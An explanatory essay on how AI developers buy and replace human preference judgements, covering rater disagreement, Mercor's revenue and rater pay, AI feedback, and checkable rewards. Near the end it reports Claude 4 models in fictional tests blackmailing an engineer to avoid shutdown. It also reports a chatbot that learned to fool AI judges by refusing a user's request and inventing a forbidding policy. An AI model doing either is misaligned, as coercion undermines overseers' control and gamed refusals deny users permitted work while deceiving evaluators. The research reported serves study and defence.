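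The largest group, at 23%, doesn't fit the table neatly. These researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. One of them may well have been wrong, but only running the experiment could show which. For questions like this, a developer might do better to spend the money on the research than on more opinions.

Sherburn (2026) took this approach in *TasteVal*, judging research decisions by their results. Human experts and AI models planned experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding model carried them out. The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best human attempts with less than half the computing, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. Models may therefore be much better at research decisions than their TASTE scores suggest, at least when they can see results and adjust. But TasteVal gives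 them the problem to work on, and much of the disagreement in TASTE was about which problems were worth solving.

Checking whether raters lack an opinion is fairly cheap, since repeating 5% of the comparisons adds about 5% to the bill. A developer can also let raters declare a tie, which Llama 2's raters couldn't do. Repeating questions won't reveal real differences between raters, though, because the strict psychiatrist, for example, would probably have given nearly every answer a 2 the second time as well.

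When experts really disagree, adding more raters makes the verdict more predictable but not more correct. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists think a chatbot must say that it's an AI, and 40% don't. A majority of three randomly chosen psychiatrists will require this 65% of the time, so the result depends heavily on whom the developer hires. A majority of 101 will require it 98% of the time. The developer has learned which view is more common, but the other 40% haven't made a mistake.

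### Whether to keep the disagreement

A developer can treat the minority's judgements as errors or as information. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) treats them as errors. It assumes, at least for statistical convenience, that each pair of answers has one true preference, and estimates that preference together with each rater's reliability. Raters who often match the estimated preferences get more weight, which changes the estimates, and the calculation repeats until the estimates settle. Pairs on which reliable raters are split then count for less in training, so a 3–2 vote affects the model less than a 5–0 vote. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods.

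Marking raters as unreliable because they disagree with the majority makes sense when they are careless. But the calculation can't easily distinguish a careless rater from a careful one who belongs to a minority school of thought. If two psychiatrists usually agreed and the third had stricter standards, it would tend to mark the third as unreliable.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping such disagreements. Its example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed only in 1963. People from different regions could reasonably prefer different answers, and a developer who keeps only the more popular answer loses the other.

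To see how often this happens, the team asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 questions about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged each question, and each could accept as many of its three answers as they liked. On 79% of the questions, more than one answer had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one of them.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had more than one answer that a majority accepted. Participants' written reasons are more informative. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted some practical advice. Two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and the language of business, because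 it explained why people feel strongly about the subject.

A reward model doesn't necessarily discard the less popular answer either, because it scores every answer. If 55% of raters prefer one answer and 45% the other, the Bradley–Terry formula puts their scores only 0.2 apart. But training then pushes the main model towards higher-scoring answers, so the less popular one may still become rare. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model to test this.

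A developer who keeps the disagreement in the data also has to decide how the chatbot should respond. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, and storing their scores separately instead of averaging them. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. The developer of a general chatbot can't choose so easily, because they don't know whether the next user will be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. For the subjects on which experts disagree most, Jafari and colleagues recommend that the chatbot respond more cautiously or that a person review the case.

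## The market for expert judgement, 2024 to 2026

A developer who wants a thousand doctors or lawyers to judge a model's answers usually pays a vendor to find them, check their credentials and manage the work. Mercor, a San Francisco company, is a useful example because journalists saw its financial documents in 2026, when it was looking for investors.

*揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese feature about Mercor, describes how three university students started the company in 2023 by finding Indian engineers for American start-ups. Their first customer paid $500 a week, and about 70% of that went to the engineer. Mercor then recruited more than a thousand engineers for AI developers through Scale AI. Some of the engineers complained about payment and management, and Mercor began selling to the AI developers directly. It later added lawyers, doctors, bankers and scientists.

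### Where a dollar goes

Customers paid Mercor $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from companies that build AI models. Mercor has told investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its largest customers.

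The $614 million is gross revenue, the total customers paid before Mercor paid its raters. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports from the same documents that about two thirds of it goes to the raters, who are contractors. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as rater pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

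When a developer pays Mercor a dollar, about 67 cents goes to the raters and Mercor keeps the other 33. Mercor uses its share to pay for staff, offices and its own use of AI models. It spends three times as much on AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to its co-founder Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

Developers pay more for expert comparisons than the raters earn, because vendors keep part of the price. If a rater earns $100 for an hour-long comparison and the vendor keeps a third of the price, the developer pays $150. A million such comparisons would cost $150 million instead of $100 million.

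Mercor has told investors that it expects its margin to rise to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At the 2030 margin, a rater would get at most $66 of that $150 if Mercor were still selling the same service. It probably won't be, since the forecast also assumes a change in what Mercor sells.

In November 2026 Mercor announced a $750 million funding round that valued it at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Some of the money went to employees who sold their shares, so the business received less than $750 million in new capital. Mercor hasn't disclosed how much went to employees (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

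That valuation makes more sense if the growth continues. Mercor's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion in June. Sacra's *Mercor*, an investor report, estimates that it reached $3 billion by the end of October. Mercor forecasts revenue of nearly $69 billion in 2030, with less than a third coming from model developers. A third would be $23 billion, about 20 times the rate at which developers were paying Mercor in early 2026. Mercor made this forecast for potential investors, and it is better evidence of the company's ambitions than of how much human judgement developers will need.

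### Advertised pay

The highest rates get the most attention. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure in its headline.

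Most listings offer much less. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), the front page of a job board with listings from dozens of vendors, gave a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150 on 5 December 2026. The board's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $60 for coding work. One vendor was offering $40 to $70 for evaluating prompts and responses, a task close to the ordinary comparison work described in earlier sections. The same vendor offered $12 to $15 for evaluating videos, in a listing on the board's *AI Video Evaluator*.

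Professionals usually earn more, but their pay varies widely between vendors. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares vendors' median advertised rates in November and early December 2026.

| Field | Lowest vendor's median | Highest vendor's median | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 4.9 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 10.0 |
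| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 3.7 |

At the top of these ranges, a doctor earns about 13 times as much as the video evaluator and a lawyer about 10 times as much. At the bottom, a lawyer earns only a few dollars more than the video evaluator.

Hiring in different countries explains only part of the spread. Among jobs open to US residents in law, medicine and finance combined, the medians still ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The work may also differ. 周 describes a Mercor listing that offered lawyers with at least two years' practice in China $70 to $80 an hour to translate and edit Chinese legal material and check its terminology. That work is skilled, but it differs from deciding which of two litigation strategies is better.

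These figures also come from advertisements, and AITraining.jobs earns a commission on some of its links. An advertisement doesn't show how many people a vendor hired or how many hours they worked. A vendor could offer a cardiologist $300 for one afternoon and hire 500 people at $20 for months.

### What raters actually earn

Mercor advertises average pay of $86 an hour, and Fortune (2026) found that Mercor's listings ranged from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Full-time work at $86 an hour would pay about $179,000 a year.

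Few of Mercor's raters can be working anything like full time at that rate. In May 2026 the company disclosed, according to 周, that it was paying out more than $14 million a week and had more than 30,000 active contractors in a week. That works out at roughly

$14,000,000 / 30,000 = $467 per person per week

or about $24,000 a year. At $86 an hour, $467 is between five and six hours' work. Alternatively, people worked longer and earned less per hour than Mercor's average suggests.

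A low weekly figure isn't necessarily a sign of hardship, since a surgeon may be quite happy to do this work for a few hours at weekends. But an average also hides large differences, and people who depend on the work need to know how many hours they will get, which they can't learn from the advertised rate.

The size of Mercor's network is similarly hard to interpret. Foody writes of more than five million experts, but only 30,000 of them, about 0.6%, do paid work for Mercor in a typical week. A developer who needs a particular kind of specialist next month therefore has a much smaller pool to draw on.

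### Projects that end without warning

*I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay about television workers who now train AI, describes a project the writer joined that was supposed to provide 20 hours of work a week for two months. It provided 10 hours a week, with frequent interruptions. After two weeks, it ended one morning without warning to the writer or the team leader.

The writer got 20 hours of work, whereas twenty hours a week for two months would have been about 173. At $75 an hour, the middle of the range for the Chinese lawyers, 173 hours would pay about $13,000 and 20 hours would pay $1,500, though the hourly rate would be as advertised in both cases.

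A larger cancellation came in November 2025, when Mercor ended a project codenamed Musen that involved Meta's short videos. 周, citing interviews by Forbes, reports that the project's chat group had once contained more than 5,000 people. Some contractors who had been earning $21 an hour were then invited to another project, Nova, at $16, a cut of 24%. Mercor called the reporting inaccurate, and Foody later said the company had made clear in its recruitment and onboarding material that Musen was temporary.

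Developers benefit from being able to add thousands of raters quickly and drop them when priorities change. This makes the raters' work insecure, and they often don't know who the customer is, because some projects use codenames. In 2026 raters also lost work when Meta paused its projects with Mercor, after hackers got into Mercor's systems through software the company used. Five contractors sued over the alleged exposure of their personal data, according to Sacra.

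Mercor uses software called Insightful to monitor some of the people it pays by the hour. The software records their time and can take periodic screenshots. Mercor's published policy requires a person to review the screenshots and the circumstances before deducting any hours. Other projects pay per completed item.

### Whether bad conditions make bad data

It would be surprising if none of this affected the quality of raters' work, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

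The best evidence concerns how vendors pay. In 2019, Scale AI's raters earned more by rushing, and OpenAI moved to hourly pay for its next summary project. But hourly pay rewards working slowly, which is presumably why vendors take screenshots. If a lawyer is comparing two legal memos, a screenshot can show that both were open but not whether the lawyer noticed a missing clause. A lawyer who stops to think may also look idle.

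Cancellations could also do harm by wasting the experience workers have gained. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers became more accurate with practice, so a developer who ends a project after two weeks and later hires new people pays for the inexperienced period twice. This is an inference from one pool of fact-checkers, and nobody has published a comparison of data from stable and unstable projects.

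Low pay is harder to assess. It may drive away people with better options, or it may just attract people who live where $16 goes further. willdepue, whose essay *A Stargate for Data* argues for a huge data-collection effort, says from personal experience that quality control "can vary massively" between data companies, but doesn't connect this to pay.

A developer also has to trust that the rater is who the vendor says they are. Sacra cites Forbes reports of manipulated bonus payments at Mercor and suspected North Korean contractors in its network. Mercor says it recovered the fraudulent payments and that they cost its customers nothing. Even so, a developer may have paid a specialist's rate for guesses if someone with a false identity did any of the judging.

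Vendors could test most of this fairly easily. They already hide questions with known answers among the real ones, so they could randomly vary pay, notice periods and monitoring and see whether accuracy on those questions changes. The test would probably cost very little compared with the more than $14 million Mercor pays its raters each week.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who finds a comparison tedious can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a program that recognised model-written text.

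That study is old, small and about writing, so a developer can't use it to estimate how many lawyers now use a chatbot to make comparisons. The temptation to use one has probably grown as chatbots have improved. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in comparisons than in writing, because a comparison may leave only a click. Requiring a written reason, as NVIDIA did, gives a checker some text to examine, but a chatbot can write that too. Screenshots might catch someone with a chatbot open in another window, though not someone using one on their phone.

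Using a chatbot doesn't always make a rater's judgement worse, and on some tasks the chatbot may be more accurate than the rater. But the developer doesn't know that raters are using one, and if three of them consult the same model, the developer is paying three experts for that model's opinion.

### Did data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. They compared the total estimated revenue of companies including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox with the total cost of the final training runs for leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

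The two sides of this comparison cover different things. A vendor's revenue comes from all its customers and projects, including test sets and data that never reached a finished model. The cost of a final training run excludes earlier experiments, failed runs and the building of data centres. Zhu and Kang say they left out research and infrastructure, so the comparison doesn't mislead a careful reader, but it doesn't show that developers spend more on data than on computing overall.

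Let f be the share of vendors' revenue that paid for data for these models, and m the total computing used for research and training, as a multiple of the final runs. The corrected ratio is

3.1 × f / m

If f is 0.7 and m is 4, the ratio falls to 0.54, which means computing costs almost twice as much as data. Even if every dollar of vendor revenue counts (f is 1), computing costs more than data once m is above 3.1.

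It was very likely above that at the largest developers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, only a minority of it on the final training runs of released models. For comparison, Scale AI's revenue from all its customers that year was about $870 million.

Zhu and Kang's total may be too low because they didn't count raters whom developers employed directly and may have missed smaller vendors. Adding up vendors' revenue can also inflate the total by counting the same dollar twice. When Mercor recruited engineers through Scale AI, a developer's payment could show up first in Scale AI's revenue and then in Mercor's.

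Their growth figure is much weaker. They report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew only 1.3-fold. But if vendors' total revenue in 2024 was, say, $2 billion, an 88-fold rise would mean they earned $23 million in 2023. That can't be right for an industry where a $500,000 contract counts as small.

Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor largely drives the figure and don't expect such growth to continue. Sacra puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $1 million at the end of 2023 and $34.6 million a year later. A company that small can multiply its revenue many times without changing the market total much. If one vendor grows from $1 million to $100 million and another from $400 million to $800 million, their growth factors average 51, but their combined revenue only slightly more than doubles.

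Zhu and Kang also examine two models whose developers published their computing costs. The clearer case is MiniMax-M1, whose reinforcement learning used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples. Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per example, at which human-made data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. This is an estimate of what the data would have cost if people had labelled it, not what MiniMax paid. The exact multiple means little because it depends on the assumed price, but the data would cost more than the computing at any price above $3.57 per example. Difficult expert work easily exceeds that price, so their basic point holds for this stage of training.

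### Seven to ten billion dollars a year

By 2026 the market was much larger. *A Stargate for Data* puts spending on data vendors at about $7 billion a year, excluding work inside the AI companies, but gives no source. The essay mentions a rumour that Mercor's revenue was $2 billion, so the estimate probably predates Mercor reaching $3 billion. Adding the extra $1 billion gives $8 billion, and if rivals also grew, the total could be near $10 billion.

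This is a large sum for human work but a modest part of what developers spend on research. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI's computing bill for research and training in 2024 was more than half of what all developers together now pay vendors, and computing budgets have grown a great deal since. Developers still spend far less on data than on computing, but the essay forecasts that data spending will pass $100 billion a year by 2030, arguing that developers will come to invest about as much in data as in computing.

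The $7 billion covers data from vendors in general, and human preference comparisons are only one of the things they sell.

### Rubrics, tasks and simulated offices

More of the money now goes on work that a developer can reuse. In some Mercor projects, one expert creates a task with a prompt, any files the model needs and a rubric for marking the result. A second expert approves the task or sends it back for changes. A person or an AI model can then apply the rubric. 周 reports Mercor's claim that AI grading agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on APEX, its test of professional work.

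Other tasks require whole working environments. For APEX-SWE, a test that Mercor built with the coding company Cognition, an engineer prepares a software fault for a model to find and repair. The engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs and hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. The engineer also provides chat records, monitoring tools and a reference solution. Tests or a rubric determine whether the model has fixed the fault. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for models to practise in.

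Experts sell knowledge of how work is done as well as opinions about the results. Sacra suggests that banks and law firms are unlikely to give AI companies records of their internal workflows, so developers hire the firms' former employees through Mercor.

Such tasks can be effective in far smaller numbers than the 1.4 million comparisons used to train Llama 2. Sacra reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases came first on the corporate law part of Mercor's test of AI agents, completing 26.6% of tasks at the first attempt. Mercor supplied both the training cases and the test, so the result may not carry over to other legal work.

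Total spending can rise while the number of human comparisons falls, because each expert task costs more. For example, if a fault-finding task took an engineer two eight-hour days at $60 an hour, it would cost $960, as much as 384 five-minute comparisons at $2.50 each.

| | Comparisons | Expert-written tasks | Raters' and experts' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 0 | $2.5 million |
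| Second year | 200,000 | 3,000 | $3.4 million |

In this example, the developer buys 80% fewer comparisons but spends 35% more. The model can attempt each task thousands of times without another person judging the result, so human judgements become a smaller share of the training feedback.

Developers have a reason to pay these prices as models improve. *A Stargate for Data* argues that an expensive dataset can be worth buying if it takes a system from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it, because until then a customer may still need a person for the last 1%. The easy comparisons from 2019 wouldn't help a system do that last 1%.

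It isn't known whether the number of human comparisons has fallen. Vendors still advertise for people to rate chatbots' answers, and Mercor's gross revenue doesn't separate comparisons from rubrics, tasks and environments. The large developers don't publish how many comparisons they buy, what they pay for each or how accurate their raters are. Zhu and Kang recommend that organisations that track computing also track spending on human data, but those organisations would need to count the comparisons too to answer this question.

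## Comparisons made by AI instead of people

Developers can avoid paying raters by having a language model make the comparisons, which is called AI feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They used the Reddit posts and summaries that OpenAI's raters had judged in 2020.

### How a model judges two summaries

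The researchers gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, instructions much like those for a human rater, explaining what makes a summary coherent, accurate and complete. They then showed it a post with two summaries and asked it to explain which was better. Finally, they gave the explanation back to the model and had it complete the line "Preferred Summary=" with a 1 or a 2. They recorded the probability the model gave each number, so a close call might enter the dataset as 60% to 40%.

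The order of the summaries affected the answer. When the researchers swapped the two summaries and asked again, the largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest version did this for 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. The researchers therefore asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the model gives summary A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%.

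PaLM 2 made the same choice as the human rater 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's estimate that people agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The comparison favours the model because the 78% covers only pairs on which the human rater was confident, while OpenAI's estimate also includes close calls. For chatbot answers, the highest agreement with human raters was 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness.

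Asking the same model many times didn't help. When the researchers averaged over 16 different explanations for each pair, the match fell to between 73% and 76%. Sixteen answers from one model are hardly independent, and the researchers suspect that the randomness they added to vary the explanations made each one worse.

### How people rated the resulting models

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on AI labels and another on human labels, and used each to train a small version of PaLM 2. People then judged the outputs.

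| | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers that people judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people compared summaries from the two trained models directly, each model won half the time.

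This is surprising because the reward model trained on AI labels was worse at predicting people's choices of summary (74.2%, compared with 79.3%). In another test, the researchers compared AI labels made with detailed instructions to those made with a one-line instruction. The reward model trained on the one-line version predicted people's choices better, but people preferred the summaries from the detailed version 59% of the time. To find out which labels are better, a developer may therefore have to train a model on each set and ask people to judge the results.

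The AI labels also seem to have been biased towards length, as human labels are. Summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. Lee and colleagues warn that AI feedback can pass a model's biases on to the next model and amplify them. They still recommend carefully trained human experts for medicine, law and employment decisions.

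### Six cents or 67 cents

Lee and colleagues estimated the price of a human label from Google's 2023 price list, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words, which comes to $0.67. For the AI label they used GPT-4's list price, although PaLM 2 had made the actual labels. Each of the two requests involved reading 830 tokens and writing 61, so a label cost

2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) = $0.057

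or about $0.06. At these prices, the 64,832 summary comparisons that OpenAI released would cost about $43,000 from people and $3,900 from a model. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and setting up the model.

AI could save far more on an expert comparison that takes an hour and costs $100. But the evidence that AI labels are good enough comes mostly from tasks that anyone can judge, where human labels are already cheap. On professional work, OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with specialists less often than the specialists agreed with each other.

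AI feedback can also solve the problem of comparisons going out of date. In another version of the experiment, PaLM 2 scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, so the researchers didn't need a reward model. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained with a reward model based on the same AI judge. Having people do the scoring would mean paying someone to read every output.

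### Written principles

Anthropic had replaced some of its human comparisons a year earlier. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles for judging which of two answers was less harmful. For each pair, they picked a principle at random and had a model apply it. One was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, which the team combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still made more than 40% of the total.

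Before this stage, the researchers had trained the chatbot on its own corrected answers. For example, when a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, the chatbot first recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to criticise its answer, and it replied that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. Its revised answer advised against the idea and explained why.

The principles an AI uses to compare replies are easier to change than a dataset of human comparisons. Anthropic's raters had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", but the company later decided that it wanted explanations instead. A developer who relies on human comparisons has to buy new ones after a change like this, while one who uses AI feedback can edit the principle and run the labelling again.

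Crowdworkers found the new model less harmful than one trained entirely on human comparisons. But Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer explanations to evasive answers, and the older model had learned from comparisons made before that instruction. The result is therefore better evidence that principles are easy to update than that a model judges harm better than people do.

AI feedback also had side effects. After too much training, the chatbot became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions, which seemed to help.

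In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a constitution that also explains the reasons for them. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write training data, including documents about the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers. These rankings can be used in training the same way as human comparisons. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the rankings it uses or how many human comparisons it still buys.

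Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that, in fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's existing preference data hadn't solved this problem. Most of the company's safety data came from ordinary chats, in which the model has no tools.

The researchers first trained Claude on examples in which it resisted temptations similar to those in the tests. Choosing the examples with an AI judge reduced misbehaviour in the tests from 22% to 15%, and choosing them with the reward model from RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think the reward model was a poor measure of how an AI should behave in such situations. A different dataset, in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. The most important step was showing Claude the relevant part of the constitution and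 having it rewrite each answer. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

### People correct the likely mistakes

A developer can also have a model label every pair and pay people to correct only the labels that look wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a method of this kind at Microsoft. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model learns from those labels.
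2. A program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Suppose GPT-4o preferred answer A, but the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2. The label doesn't fit the pattern of the others, so it may be a mistake.
3. The program reverses the labels that the reward model most strongly disagrees with. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each counted four times, and from the AI labels that look most reliable. The process then repeats.

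To save more human work, the researchers ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. One dataset was HH-RLHF, which contains 161,000 of Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers. The other contains 93,000 of OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries.

| | Chatbot answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
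| Accuracy of the reward model after corrections | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Human labels needed, as a share of the full dataset | 6% | 7% |

When people judged the same number of pairs, each human label on chatbot answers improved accuracy about 16 times as much with the targeted method as with randomly chosen pairs. On summaries, it improved accuracy five times as much.

At Lee and colleagues' prices, human labels for all 93,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $62,000. Labelling 7% of them by hand would cost $4,400, and AI labels for the random quarter would add $1,400. The doubtful pairs probably take people longer than average, but even if each human label cost twice as much, the total would be about $10,000, plus the computing to train the reward models.

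However, the accuracy figures depend on an unusual answer key. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the labels from the datasets' original raters, then reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels for chatbot answers and 20% of those for summaries. They used the altered labels both as the answer key and as the "human" corrections to GPT-4o's labels, instead of hiring people to make those corrections.

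The researchers altered the labels to remove the original raters' mistakes, and probably removed some. On chatbot answers, a model trained on the altered labels beat a baseline 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the originals. But after the alterations, the original raters matched the answer key only 75% and 80% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o did. The experiment's corrections to GPT-4o were correct by definition, but if a developer hired similar raters to make them, many would be wrong by this standard. A real project would probably need more human labels, better raters or both.

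The final models were also judged by an AI instead of people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with the baseline's. On the chatbot data, it preferred the RLTHF model's answers 58.1% of the time and those of the model trained on the full set of altered labels 55.7% of the time.

A consistent bias could also escape correction, because the method flags labels that don't fit the pattern. If GPT-4o always preferred the longer answer, the reward model would learn the same preference, and those labels would rarely be sent to a person. Xu and colleagues also have people check some of the labels that look most reliable, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 161 chatbot pairs. They could reveal that GPT-4o had misunderstood the task but might miss a moderate preference for length.

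### Choosing which comparisons to buy

Developers can also save money by asking people to compare the pairs that would improve the reward model most. Methods for finding those pairs have improved since OpenAI's mixed results with simulated robots. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes one that uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. The method has a mathematical guarantee on the number of comparisons needed, which depends on how hard the problem is. In tests, it consistently produced better reward models than earlier methods.

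Choosing which pairs to compare gets harder when AI judges supply some of the labels. A developer might measure a judge's bias on a sample of human comparisons and correct for it. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this correction may fail once the developer starts selecting pairs, because the selected pairs differ from the original sample. For instance, if a judge favours longer responses only on close calls, a program that looks for close calls would collect many of the judge's most biased labels.

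Du and colleagues' method estimates the quality of the answers and the judge's bias together. It searches for pairs of answers that can separate the two. The researchers tested it on Chatbot Arena data with 17 AI judges and found that it can lose its advantage if it learns an inaccurate model of the bias, so it still needs enough reliable human data.

For some tasks, a developer can pay an expert for the correct answer instead of a comparison. For example, a radiologist could write a diagnosis or choose the better of two written by an AI. The radiologist's own diagnosis contains more information but costs more. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between expert answers and comparisons.

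### Work that a program can check

Some outputs don't need to be compared, because a program can check whether they are correct. For code, the program can run it on test inputs and check the results. For a mathematical proof written in a formal language, a proof checker can check that every step follows from the rules. During training, the model receives a reward for each output that passes, and the checks cost little to run.

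People still have to specify what counts as success. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training produced programs that passed two easy tests but failed harder ones. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. But people need to write the tests or the statement only once.

A program can often check only some parts of professional work. It can confirm that a legal brief cites real cases and fits the page limit, but it can't test whether the main argument is persuasive. A business plan is similarly hard to test, because nobody can try the same plan in the same market a thousand times.

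### Training a model to fool its judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether AI judges could fill this gap if they reasoned before giving a score. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used the open model gpt-oss-120b instead of people as the "gold-standard" judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to predict its scores. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained chatbots to score highly with each small judge and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

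The chatbots trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned almost perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did penalising the chatbots for drifting from their starting point.

With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. But the high scores went to answers that didn't do what users asked. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The chatbot refused, saying that platform policy forbade it to write essays. It then added a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It used the same strategy in all 100 of the outputs that the researchers read.

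The AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, still gave these answers high scores after its instructions were rewritten several times to warn it about the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the second version of ArenaHard, so a second opinion from a different AI judge would have been misleading too. The small chatbot using the trick, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on creative writing there, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

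The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured beforehand, wouldn't have predicted any of this. One judge that didn't reason, but had rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, scored 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and a reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet chatbots trained with the first judge got low scores from gpt-oss-120b, while those trained with the second learned to fool gpt-oss-120b. Agreement on a fixed set of ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a judge will score answers that a chatbot has learned to write for it.

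The judges in the experiment are now old, and stronger ones may well be harder to fool. The chatbots also trained for a long time with no human feedback. But a small chatbot learned to fool a judge many times its size, so a developer can't assume that a more capable judge is safe.

Developers keep using AI judges anyway because they cost much less than people. In this experiment, the reasoning judge ran on 32 processors for about 120 hours. At $2.50 per processor-hour, that is $9,600 for at least 1.2 million judgements, or less than a cent each. Paying people $2.50 per judgement would have cost about $3 million.

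### People still have to check the judge

People can catch the worst failures by judging a small number of outputs. Reading 100 outputs at two minutes each takes a little over three hours, and anyone could see that the invented policies were nonsense. But the check has to include outputs from late in training, because the chatbot took hundreds of steps to find the trick.

Checking an AI judge for a moderate bias takes more work. If the judge matches people on 78% of 400 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The 400 human comparisons cost $268 at $0.67 each, or $40,000 if specialists make them at $100 each. The developer should repeat the check whenever the judge or the chatbot changes much. This still costs far less than having specialists make a million comparisons.

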